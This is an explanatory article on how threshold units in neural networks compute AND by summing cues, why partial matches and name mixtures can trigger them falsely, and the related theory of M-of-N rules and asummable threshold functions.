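# How neural networks approximate AND by adding up partial evidence, and when partial matches trigger them by mistake

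## How can adding inputs and applying a threshold compute AND?

An artificial neural network computes by passing lists of numbers through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, adds up the products, and gives an output only if the total passes a threshold. The logical operation AND gives "true" only when all of its conditions hold. AND isn't built into the unit, but with the right multipliers and threshold the unit gives the same answers, at least for inputs that are either fully present or fully absent. The idea dates from the 1940s and is now a common explanation of how a large language model (a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text) might recognise a particular combination of words.

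A good language model continues the phrase "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Many people are named Michael or Jordan, so neither name alone would justify that continuation. A Google DeepMind team that traced how one model recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes in 2023 concluded from this that the model must somehow compute an AND over the parts of the name. A cue is a piece of input evidence, such as "the first name is Michael". A conjunction is the condition that all cues in a given set are present.

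### Tokens, vectors and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds an activation vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed so far about that token and its context. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, each vector has 12,288 entries (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *How might LLMs store facts*).

A list of 12,288 numbers also describes an arrow in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and many recognisable properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space. A feature is a property together with its direction. The dot product of a vector and a feature's direction measures how strongly the vector carries that feature. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) adopts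 a common simplification, in which the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present.

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, using parallel mechanisms called attention heads. MLP layers contain the neurons and process each position separately.

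A neuron has one number, a weight, for each entry of the activation vector. It multiplies every entry by its weight and adds the products, so that it in effect takes the dot product of the activation vector with a direction of its own. It then adds one more number, the bias, which stays the same whatever the input. The result is the pre-activation, and a non-linear function turns this into the neuron's output:

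output = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w the list of weights, b the bias and f the non-linear function. The simplest choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers as they are. A neuron fires when its output is above zero. With ReLU, this happens exactly when the weighted sum is greater than −b, so a negative bias sets a threshold. For example, if the bias is −1, the sum must exceed 1.

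*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced a smoother function, the GELU, which many models have used. It multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative values become almost zero, with a gradual change in between.

The newest models typically no longer use ReLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use SwiGLU, a unit that multiplies two weighted sums together after passing one of them through a smooth function. The formula for SwiGLU in *Prox* (2026) has no bias term, but a weight on any entry of the input vector that always has the same value acts as a bias. The arithmetic is still easiest to see in a plain ReLU neuron.

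### A neuron for one name

In an example from Sanderson and Sun, "Michael" and "Jordan" are assumed to be one token each. The vector at the position of "Jordan" starts out with information about "Jordan" only, and an MLP layer cannot access the previous token, so an attention head must first copy information about "Michael" to that position. The vector there is then a sum of two directions, one for "first name Michael" and one for "surname Jordan".

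There is fair evidence that real models do something like this early in processing. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a first stage in which attention joins neighbouring tokens that belong to one word or one entity, such as a first and last name. The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia 2.8B, where the first two layers join these tokens. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace those layers with the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, with a modest loss of accuracy. The two vectors come from separate tables, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname.

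How much the copying matters depends on the text. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) took the layer 1 attention output from one text and inserted it while the model was processing another. The swap closed 50.8% of the gap between the two texts' representations at a much later layer for words artificially split into pieces, but 6.2% for pairs of ordinary words such as "the cat". A full name resembles both cases because it is two separate words that refer to one person.

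In a three-dimensional example, the first entry of the vector stands for "first name Michael", the second for "surname Jordan" and the third for "basketball". Before the attention layer, the vector at "Jordan" is (0, 1, 0). The attention head adds (1, 0, 0), which gives (1, 1, 0). A neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1 then has a weighted sum of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and a pre-activation of 2 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second half of the MLP layer multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's own direction and adds the result back to the vector. If this neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), the vector becomes (1, 1, 1), and later layers can use the "basketball" entry.

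The neuron computes ReLU(first + last − 1), where first and last are the two cues, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The table gives the result for four names, with GELU for comparison.

| Name | First-name cue | Surname cue | Sum | Pre-activation | ReLU output | GELU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
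| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |

With ReLU, the neuron fires only for Michael Jordan. Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan are partial matches, meaning inputs with only some of the required cues, and both bring the sum to the threshold but not above it. GELU gives nearly the same pattern, but the unrelated name produces a small negative output instead of zero.

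If two cues are each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), their sum is 0, 1 or 2, and it is 2 only when both are present. A unit that activates when the sum exceeds a threshold therefore computes AND if the threshold is at least 1 and less than 2. Hänni and colleagues write this as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ AND x₂.

The neuron adds the inputs for "Michael" and "Jordan" and passes only the total to the ReLU, so it doesn't test for each name separately. This loses information about which name was present. The rows for Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan have identical numbers from the sum onwards, even though the two names have no part in common. The loss does no harm with two all-or-nothing cues, because the total is enough to determine whether both are present.

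With a third input, the same neuron no longer computes AND. Suppose it also has a weight of 1 on the cue "the text is about basketball", and its bias stays at −1. A story about Michael Phelps attending a basketball game supplies two of the three cues, so the total is 2 and the neuron fires although the surname is wrong. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, a neuron fires whenever at least two of its inputs are present, however many inputs it has. For this neuron to require all three cues, its bias has to drop to −2.

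Hänni and colleagues use this looser behaviour to avoid having a separate neuron for every pair of features, which would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1. To check whether a particular pair is present, they average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Any one of these neurons may fire because of another pair, but the average is close to the right answer if only a few features are present at a time.

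### The same unit as an OR

Raising the bias from −1 to 0 while keeping the same weights turns the neuron into an OR, which gives "true" when at least one condition holds. Michael Jordan now gives an output of 2, Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan give 1 each, and Serena Williams still gives 0. The neuron fires, meaning its output is above zero, for anyone with either name, as an OR should. However, the output is no longer a simple yes or no, because it is twice as large when both names are present.

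For two cues of weight 1, any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives AND, and any bias above −1 and up to 0 gives OR. At −2 or below the neuron never fires, and above 0 it always does. With any number of such cues, a bias of −(k − 1) makes the neuron fire when at least k of them are present. Setting k to 1 gives OR, and setting it to the number of cues gives AND. Values in between give rules such as "at least three out of five".

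The idea goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), in which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when a fixed number of its synapses are excited within a short period. They showed that the cell's connections and threshold determine whether it computes AND or OR. Their cell outputs only a yes or a no, whereas a ReLU neuron also outputs how far the total exceeded the threshold.

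### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron for Michael Jordan is a teaching device. Sanderson and Sun warn that individual neurons in real models rarely stand for one clean feature, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore often study features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each feature's value is again a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, plus a bias, passed through ReLU, and Bricken and colleagues note that this closely resembles an MLP layer. Newer versions often replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves the sum unchanged if it is above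 a positive cut-off, learned for each feature, and otherwise outputs zero (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). With weights of 1 on our two cues, a bias of 0 and a cut-off of 1, such a feature would output 2 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three names in the table. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports one feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" and another that is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both are thresholded sums, whatever cues they add. We use the word "unit" for both neurons and features of this kind.

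### When cues are a matter of degree

So far, cues have been exactly 0 or 1, but in a trained network they are graded. One reason is that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. A dot product with one direction therefore also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present, which Shi, Li and colleagues call interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A cue can also exceed 1, and Sanderson and Sun explicitly set aside the question of what a larger value would mean.

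Once cues can take any value, different inputs can give the same total. For the neuron with a bias of −1, a faint "Michael Jordan", with both cues at 0.8, gives a total of 1.6 and an output of 0.6. So does a name with a first-name cue of 1.4 and a surname cue of only 0.2. This second input is a coincidental crossing, because it is a partial match that passes the threshold although the conjunction is false. A threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude the faint "Michael Jordan", because both have the same total.

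## When do partial matches cross the threshold together?

The Michael Jordan neuron, ReLU(first + last − 1), outputs 0.4 when both cues are at 0.7, and also when one cue is at 1.4 and the other is absent.

As an invented example, suppose the direction for "Michelle" overlaps with the one for "Michael" enough to give a first-name cue of 0.7, and "Gordon" gives a surname cue of 0.7 for "Jordan". The neuron then fires on "Michelle Gordon", although both names are wrong. But the real Michael Jordan could produce the same two cues, for example if an attention head copied the first name only faintly and other features partly cancelled the surname. Multiplying the cues instead of adding them would separate two cues at 0.7 (product 0.49) from a single cue at 1.4 (product 0). But no function of the two cues could separate Michelle Gordon from this faint Michael Jordan, because the cues are identical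 in both cases.

Raising the threshold enough to reject such partial matches also rejects true conjunctions with the same total. The table compares the original neuron with one whose bias is −1.5.

| Input | First-name cue | Surname cue | Sum | Output, threshold 1 | Output, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, clear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Michael Jordan, faint | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
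| Michelle Gordon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Michael Phelps, exaggerated first name | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Michael Gordon | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Michael Gordon still activates the neuron at the higher threshold. Raising the threshold to at least 1.7 would prevent this false positive, but the neuron would then miss every Michael Jordan whose two cues average 0.85 or less.

A threshold can avoid both errors only if the cues don't vary too much. Suppose an absent cue always reads 0 and a present one reads anything from c to a. The weakest true conjunction sums to 2c, and the strongest one-cue match sums to a, so an error-free threshold exists only if a is less than 2c. If cues vary between 0.7 and 1.3, a threshold of 1.35 works, because it lies between 1.3 and 1.4. If they vary between 0.6 and 1.3, no threshold works, because the weakest conjunction sums to only 1.2. Lookalikes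 such as "Gordon" make errors harder to avoid, because the missing cue then adds to the sum too.

### More cues leave less room for error

If n cues are each 0 or 1 and have equal weight w, their weighted sum is nw when all are present and (n − 1)w when one is missing. The threshold of an AND must lie between these two values. The gap between them is w, which is 1/n of the full sum, so it is half the full sum for two cues and a tenth for ten.

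The natural place for the threshold is the middle of the gap, at (n − ½)w. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) puts it there when translating logical rules into networks. Its units apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to the pre-activation z, and w is usually 4. With every cue present, the pre-activation is then 2 and the output is 0.88; with one cue missing, they are −2 and 0.12. These outputs don't depend on the number of cues, provided that every cue is exactly 0 or 1.

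When cues are graded, the number of cues matters a great deal. The next table assumes weights of 1 and a threshold in the middle of the gap. The third column gives the uniform shortfall at which the unit starts to miss a true conjunction. The fourth gives the uniform excess at which the remaining cues make up for a missing one. The last column gives the share of true conjunctions that the unit misses if each cue instead has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

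| Number of cues | Gap as share of full sum | Shortfall that causes a miss | Excess that causes a false alarm | Misses with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 13% |

Independent errors across n cues partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of n. If every cue falls short by the same amount, the total shortfall grows in proportion to n. In both cases, the threshold stays half a cue below the full sum.

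Larger weights don't help against errors in the cues, because doubling every weight and the threshold also doubles the effect of each error. Unequal weights shrink the margin between a full match and the hardest partial match to reject, which lacks only the cue with the smallest weight. That margin equals the smallest weight, which can't be more than 1/n of the total for n cues, so equal weights give an AND the largest possible margin. A unit that must accept many different pairs has a smaller margin than an AND.

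### Rules that accept partial matches

If the threshold drops below (n − 1)w, the unit can fire even when cues are missing. A condition of the form "at least M of these N" is usually called an M-of-N rule. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin found that trained networks can end up with such rules even when they start from strict ANDs.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built a network from rules that experts had written, with one unit for each conclusion and a large weight for each condition. They also connected the units to the remaining inputs with weights near zero, so that training could pick up evidence the experts had overlooked. After training the network on labelled examples, they turned it back into rules. To do this, they grouped similar weights at each unit, replaced each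 weight with its group's average, removed groups that never affected whether the unit fired, and readjusted the thresholds.

Towell and Shavlik's shorter account of the method, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the last step with a unit that has seven inputs. Three of the weights average 6.1, the other four average 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. One strong input plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is not enough. Two strong inputs alone give 12.2, which is enough. The weak inputs therefore never change the result, and the unit computes "at least 2 of these 3". If the threshold were 10.4, one strong input plus all four weak ones would also activate the unit.

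The first of the two molecular biology tests was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein binds to start reading a gene. DNA is a sequence of four bases, written A, C, G and T. The examples were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long. The experts' rules required particular bases in two binding regions, called minus-10 and minus-35 after their distance from the start of the gene, and a further pattern related to the twist of the DNA.

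These strict rules rejected all 106 examples, so they correctly classified only the 53 sequences that weren't promoters. The rules listed the most common base at each position, but none of those bases occurs in every promoter. Three of the bases in the minus-10 region each occur with a probability of about 0.85. If they varied independently, all three would match in only 61% of promoters, and the full rules required many more than three matches.

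Training loosened the rules. One original minus-10 rule required the bases T, A, A and T at fixed positions. In a corresponding trained rule, each of these bases adds 3.8, and the total must exceed 10. At two of the four positions, a second-choice base adds 3.0 and a contrary base subtracts 3.0. Any other base adds nothing.

| Bases at the four positions | Sum | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| All four match | 15.2 | Yes |
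| Three match, the other counts zero | 11.4 | Yes |
| Two match, one is a second choice, one counts zero | 10.6 | Yes |
| Three match, one is contrary | 8.4 | No |
| Two match, the others count zero | 7.6 | No |

Similarly, an original minus-35 rule required all six bases CTTGAC, while a trained one accepts any three of five of those bases. Another trained rule requires at least two of the bases C, A and T at three positions and forbids certain other bases there. The forbidden bases include every alternative to the A, so the rule in effect requires the A and at least one of the C and the T. Negative weights can thus make a cue necessary even in a unit that adds up evidence.

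The trained network still required both binding regions through a strict AND at the top, but the units that supplied the AND's two inputs accepted partial matches. The network no longer used the rules about the twist of the DNA.

The second test was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the parts it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 sequences of 60 bases each, drawn from a set in which about half contained no junction. The starting rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, mainly because their output was nearly always "no junction". They correctly classified 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other. One of the biologists' rules was already an M-of-N rule, which required C or T in at least 6 of 10 positions.

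M-of-N rules capture most of what these networks do. On the training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. On new examples, the promoter rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from, and significantly more accurate than those of four other methods. The splice-junction rules were about as accurate as the network and two of the rival methods.

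The extracted rules are much worse at reproducing the networks' mistakes. When the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it in only 10% of cases for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik attribute such differences mainly to the cumulative effect of many small weights, which the extraction removes. In a separate test on artificial data, the rules usually needed fewer examples than the network to get every case right. Towell and Shavlik again point to the small weights, which had picked up accidental patterns in the training examples that misled the network on new ones. In such cases, many contributions that would not matter alone add up by coincidence to cross the threshold.

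The method works only on networks built from rules, and it assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. Towell and Shavlik also note that DNA problems may suit M-of-N rules unusually well, because a protein can bind once enough of the possible chemical bonds have formed.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for M-of-N rules in image classifiers that had not started from rules. In the final layers of three such networks, simple rules matched the network at least 98.7% of the time. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and simple rules also poorly described the final layer of a network trained in a different way. For the inner layer that rules described worst, they suspect that many inputs were individually too weak to include in a rule but together added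 enough noise to change the result.

### Interference from unrelated features

In a language model, much of this noise is interference from features unrelated to the conjunction, which Shi and colleagues call cross-talk. They distinguish it from a residual that the list of features doesn't account for. Cross-talk can be substantial even if each overlap is tiny. If 100 unrelated features are present, and each independently adds or subtracts 0.02 with equal probability, their total has a standard deviation of 0.2. If all 100 happen to be positive, they add 2, as much as a full match for "Michael Jordan".

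Averaging over many shared neurons reduces this noise, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but a network can compute only a limited number of ANDs this way. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that if the weights of a network with n neurons per layer can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs, the list can have at most about n²/log n entries. The number of features a network can store without computing on them is much larger and grows exponentially with n. These results show what a network could do with suitable weights, but Shi and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee that training finds those weights.

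Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. With 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time, training produced a solution in which every input feeds into every neuron. Typically, about three quarters of a neuron's input weights are 0.1 and the rest are −0.25. If two inputs both have a weight of 0.1 and the bias is 0.05, the neuron outputs 0.15 when one is active and 0.25 when both are. This difference of 0.1 is smaller than the standard deviation of the interference, which is about 0.26 by Newgas's formula. A single neuron therefore detects AND very poorly, and the network depends on combining hundreds of them.

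When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these solutions just added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by about 0.4, without computing AND. They output roughly 0.4 when one input was active and 0.8 when both were.

### Rare conjunctions and common partial matches

If partial matches are much more common than true conjunctions, most of a detector's activations can be false alarms even when it rarely fires on a partial match. In a hypothetical unit with a threshold of 1.5, a one-cue match has a sum of 1, a true conjunction has a sum of 2, and interference adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A one-cue match crosses the threshold if the noise exceeds 0.5, or 2.5 standard deviations, which happens about 0.6% of the time. The unit fires on 99.4% of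 true conjunctions.

Now suppose there are a million one-cue matches for every 1,000 true conjunctions. The unit fires on 994 of the true conjunctions and about 6,210 of the one-cue matches, so only about 14% of its firings are correct. A higher threshold raises this percentage but makes the unit miss more true conjunctions.

| Threshold | True conjunctions detected | False alarms per 1,000 true conjunctions | Share of firings that are correct |
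|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 6,210 | 14% |
| 1.6 | 97.7% | 1,350 | 42% |
| 1.7 | 93.3% | 233 | 80% |
| 1.8 | 84.1% | 32 | 96% |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 0.3 | 99.9% |

The threshold that minimizes total errors is 1.5 + σ² ln r, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and r is the number of one-cue matches per true conjunction. If the two are equally common, ln r is zero and the best threshold is 1.5, halfway between the two sums. With r = 1,000, the best threshold is about 1.78, and the unit misses 13% of true conjunctions.

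Reducing the noise is far more effective than moving the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the original threshold of 1.5 produces about 0.3 false alarms per 1,000 true conjunctions and misses almost none. Averaging four units would reduce the noise this much if their noise were independent, but it would help less if the same unrelated features disturbed all four.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what the unit outputs when it fires. A ReLU unit outputs only the excess over the threshold. In the invented case with a threshold of 1.5, that excess averages 0.06 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a true conjunction. True conjunctions therefore make up 14% of the firings but about 56% of the total output, and later layers could largely ignore the small values. JumpReLU removes most of this difference because it outputs the whole sum once the sum exceeds the threshold.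 False alarms then average 1.56, against 2.0 for true conjunctions, and true conjunctions supply only 17% of the total output.

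## Can one unit accept many names and reject mixtures of them?

The false alarms described so far came from missing conditions, weak cues or noise, but a unit that has to accept several names can make mistakes even when every cue is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a unit should fire for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not for the mixtures "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". No choice of weights and threshold lets a single unit do this.

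Google DeepMind raised this problem for a neuron whose input weights are the sum of the vectors for all players of one sport.

### The swap argument

A unit's score for a name is its weighted sum before the bias. If the unit reads the two parts of the name separately, the score is one number for the first name plus another for the surname. It follows that

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

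because both sides add up the same four numbers. If both players score above the threshold t, the left side is greater than 2t, and so is the right side. Two scores of t or less can't add up to more than 2t, so at least one mixture passes.

The table shows three attempts to choose the four numbers, all with a threshold of 1.5.

| Michael, Jordan, Tim, Duncan | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | Michael Duncan | Tim Jordan |
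|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, −1, −1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The second and third attempts reject Tim Jordan, but only by raising Michael Duncan's score above those of the real players. With ReLU, the unit outputs 0.5 for each real player and, in the second attempt, 1.5 for Michael Duncan. In general, if the unit rejects one mixture, its output for the other is at least as large as its outputs for the two real names combined. Later layers therefore can't filter out these false alarms by ignoring small values, although that would work for many false alarms caused by noise.

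The argument requires only that "Michael" adds the same amount to the score whichever surname follows. The cues can take values other than 0 and 1, and the weights can be negative. "Michael" may also activate other features, such as one for men's names, but their effect on the score is part of what "Michael" adds.

### From two people to many

If k people all have different first names and different surnames, the swap argument applies to each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair has two mixtures of its own, so there are k(k − 1) mixtures. A unit that accepts all k people must therefore accept at least half of the mixtures. That is at least 45 of 90 for ten people, and it would be more than 1.1 million for 1,500 people with no names in common.

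Some units accept exactly half of the mixtures, so this bound is the best possible. For example, if the people are numbered from 1 to k, a unit can give person i's first name a score of i and their surname a score of −i, with a threshold of −0.5. Every real name then scores 0 and passes. The mixture of first name i with surname j scores i − j, so it passes exactly when i is greater than j, which is true for one of the two mixtures from each pair of people.

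The next table shows the scores for three people: Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan and Serena Williams. The real names are on the diagonal.

| First name | Jordan (−1) | Duncan (−2) | Williams (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael (1) | 0, passes | −1, fails | −2, fails |
| Tim (2) | 1, passes | 0, passes | −1, fails |
| Serena (3) | 2, passes | 1, passes | 0, passes |

Three of the six mixtures pass: Tim Jordan, Serena Jordan and Serena Duncan. All three score higher than the real names. A ReLU unit with this threshold outputs 0.5 for each real person and 2.5 for Serena Jordan. With ten people, the highest output for a mixture would be 9.5.

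Other choices of scores can't make the average output lower for the mixtures than for the real names. Each first name and each surname appears in k − 1 mixtures, so the mixtures and the real names have the same average score. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which can't lower the average for the mixtures.

However, the bound counts all possible mixtures equally, however rare they are in text. A good ordering of the people could make the unit reject common mixtures and accept rare ones. This has limits, because the choice of which mixture to reject for one pair of people affects the choices for other pairs. For example, no unit that accepts the three real people can reject Michael Duncan, Tim Williams and Serena Jordan all at once. These mixtures use the same six parts as the real names, so their scores add up to the same total and can't all fall below the threshold.

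If a unit recognises only m of the people it should, the bound falls to m(m − 1)/2 mixtures. A unit that accepts no mixtures can therefore recognise at most one person from a group in which no two people share a name.

Adding a third part to each name doesn't remove the problem. Martin Luther King and Ruth Bader Ginsburg have six mixtures, which form three pairs:

- Martin Luther Ginsburg and Ruth Bader King
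- Martin Bader King and Ruth Luther Ginsburg
- Martin Bader Ginsburg and Ruth Luther King

Each pair uses all six parts once, so a unit that accepts both real people must accept at least one mixture from each pair.

### Which names can one unit accept?

The swap argument doesn't apply to people who share a first name or a surname. Swapping the surnames of Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps gives the same two names. A unit with weights of 2 for Michael and 1 each for Jordan and Phelps, and a threshold of 2.5, accepts both names and no others.

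There is also no conflict if one of the mixtures is the name of someone the unit should recognise. If a third player were called Michael Duncan, the second set of scores in the first table would be exactly right.

These cases suggest a test for any finite set of two-part names. The set passes if swapping the surnames of any two of its names always produces at least one name that is also in the set. A single unit can accept exactly the names in the set if and only if the set passes. The swap argument shows that passing is necessary.

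Passing the test is also sufficient. If "Michael" had a surname that "Tim" lacked and Tim had one that Michael lacked, swapping the two surnames would give two names outside the set, so the set would fail. In a set that passes, for any two first names, the surnames of one include all those of the other, so we can number the surnames such that each first name goes with surnames 1 through some number r. The unit gives exactly the right answers if each first name scores its r, surname j scores −j, and the threshold is −0.5. In the table for three people, for example, Michael passes with one surname, Tim with two and Serena with all three.

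Graph theorists reached the same result by a different route. A set of names can be drawn as a row of dots for first names, a row of dots for surnames, and a line joining the two parts of each name. If the surnames nest in the way just described, the drawing is a chain graph. *Sandwich Monotonicity and Recognition of Weighted Graph Classes* (2025) credits Hammer, Peled and Sun with the theorem that a two-row graph is a chain graph exactly when it contains no "2K₂". A 2K₂ is two lines with no other lines between their four ends, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan when neither Michael Duncan nor Tim Jordan is in the set. *Some spectral properties of chain graphs* (2017) lists several equivalent descriptions, including one that assigns a number to each dot and joins two dots when their numbers differ by at least a fixed amount.

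The condition also appears in the theory of preferences, where the question is when numbers can represent a set of comparisons. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) credits Fishburn (1970) and Mirkin (1972) with independently finding a version for comparisons within one set. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) gives the version for comparisons between two different sets, which applies to first names and surnames. Infinite sets need a further condition, which finite sets always satisfy.

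Real people's names are very unlikely to pass the test, because for any two first names, one would have to occur with every surname that occurs with the other.

### Asummability

The name problem is a case of a general theorem about what one threshold unit can compute. A Boolean function takes a list of zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. It is a threshold function if a single unit, with some choice of weights and threshold, gives the right answer for every input.

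Couceiro, Lehtonen and Schölzel (2013), in *A Complete Classification of Equational Classes of Threshold Functions Included in Clones*, define asummability, the property that determines whether one unit can accept the names and reject their mixtures. A function is asummable if no group of inputs for which it returns 1 has the same entry-by-entry sum as an equally large group for which it returns 0. Inputs may be repeated within a group. A Boolean function is a threshold function if and only if it is asummable.

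Tagawa (1975), in *Sufficient Conditions for Switching Functions to Be Threshold Ones and Their Applications*, calls this the asummability theorem and credits it to two 1961 papers, Elgot's *Truth functions realizable by single threshold organs* and Chow's *On the characterization of threshold functions*.

The XOR ("exclusive or") function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, fails the test. The next table compares it with the name problem. The four entries for each name stand for Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan.

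| Problem | Inputs to accept | Inputs to reject | Total of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Names | Michael Jordan (1, 0, 1, 0) and Tim Duncan (0, 1, 0, 1) | Michael Duncan (1, 0, 0, 1) and Tim Jordan (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Accepting two names while rejecting their mixtures is almost the same problem as computing XOR. If the only possible names are Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, the cues "the first name is Tim" and "the surname is Duncan" are enough to identify each one. Both cues are absent for Michael Jordan and both are present for Tim Duncan, while each mixture has exactly one. XOR therefore returns 1 for the mixtures and 0 for the real names. Reversing the signs of the weights and adjusting the threshold would turn a unit that accepts only the real names into one that computes XOR.

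The swap argument, applied to longer lists, proves one half of the theorem. The scores of m accepted inputs add up to more than m times the threshold, while the scores of m rejected inputs add up to at most that amount. The two lists of inputs therefore can't have the same sum, because their scores would then have the same sum too.

The other half is that equal totals are the only possible obstacle. If no unit computes the function, no flat surface separates the inputs to accept from those to reject, so some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. Because every entry is 0 or 1, we can always choose weights for these averages that are ratios of whole numbers. Multiplying the weights by a common denominator gives the number of times to list each input, which produces two equally long lists with the same total.

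Tagawa notes that checking groups of two is enough for functions of up to eight variables. Functions of more variables may need larger groups. Couceiro and colleagues use a theorem by Taylor and Zwicker, which shows that a function can pass the test for all groups of up to k inputs and still fail for groups of k + 1. For sets of two-part names, however, the swap test for pairs is always enough.

Tagawa also proves that if a unit accepts two inputs that differ in d + 1 entries, it must accept more than 2ᵈ inputs in total. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan differ in all four entries, so d is 3 and a unit that accepts both must accept at least nine of the 16 possible inputs. This is because the 16 inputs form eight pairs that each add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The two players are one pair, and the unit must accept at least one input from each of the other seven. Many of these inputs aren't names, such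 as "Michael" and "Tim" together without a surname. A unit with four weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 accepts 11 of the 16.

### Combining the parts before adding them

The swap argument applies only to a single additive score. In a whole network, an intermediate layer can respond to combinations of names and a later unit can add up those responses, so "Michael" no longer has to contribute the same amount to every full name. In the model that Google DeepMind studied, most of the MLP layers depart substantially from the sum rule.

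Even a single unit can avoid the limit if it multiplies two weighted sums, as SwiGLU does. Many transformers also rescale the activation vector before it enters an MLP layer. The scaling factor depends on the whole name, so the sum rule for a neuron's score becomes approximate. The approximation is good if the vectors for the four names have similar lengths.

An intermediate layer solves the swap problem only if it detects the right combinations. Detecting adjacent pairs of names, for example, still leaves the problem for names that share a middle part. Suppose a later unit adds up the detected pairs to recognise the actors Tommy Lee Jones and Jamie Lee Curtis. The relevant pairs are "Tommy Lee", "Lee Jones", "Jamie Lee" and "Lee Curtis". The mixtures Tommy Lee Curtis and Jamie Lee Jones together contain the same four pairs, so a unit that accepts both actors must also accept at least one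 of the mixtures.

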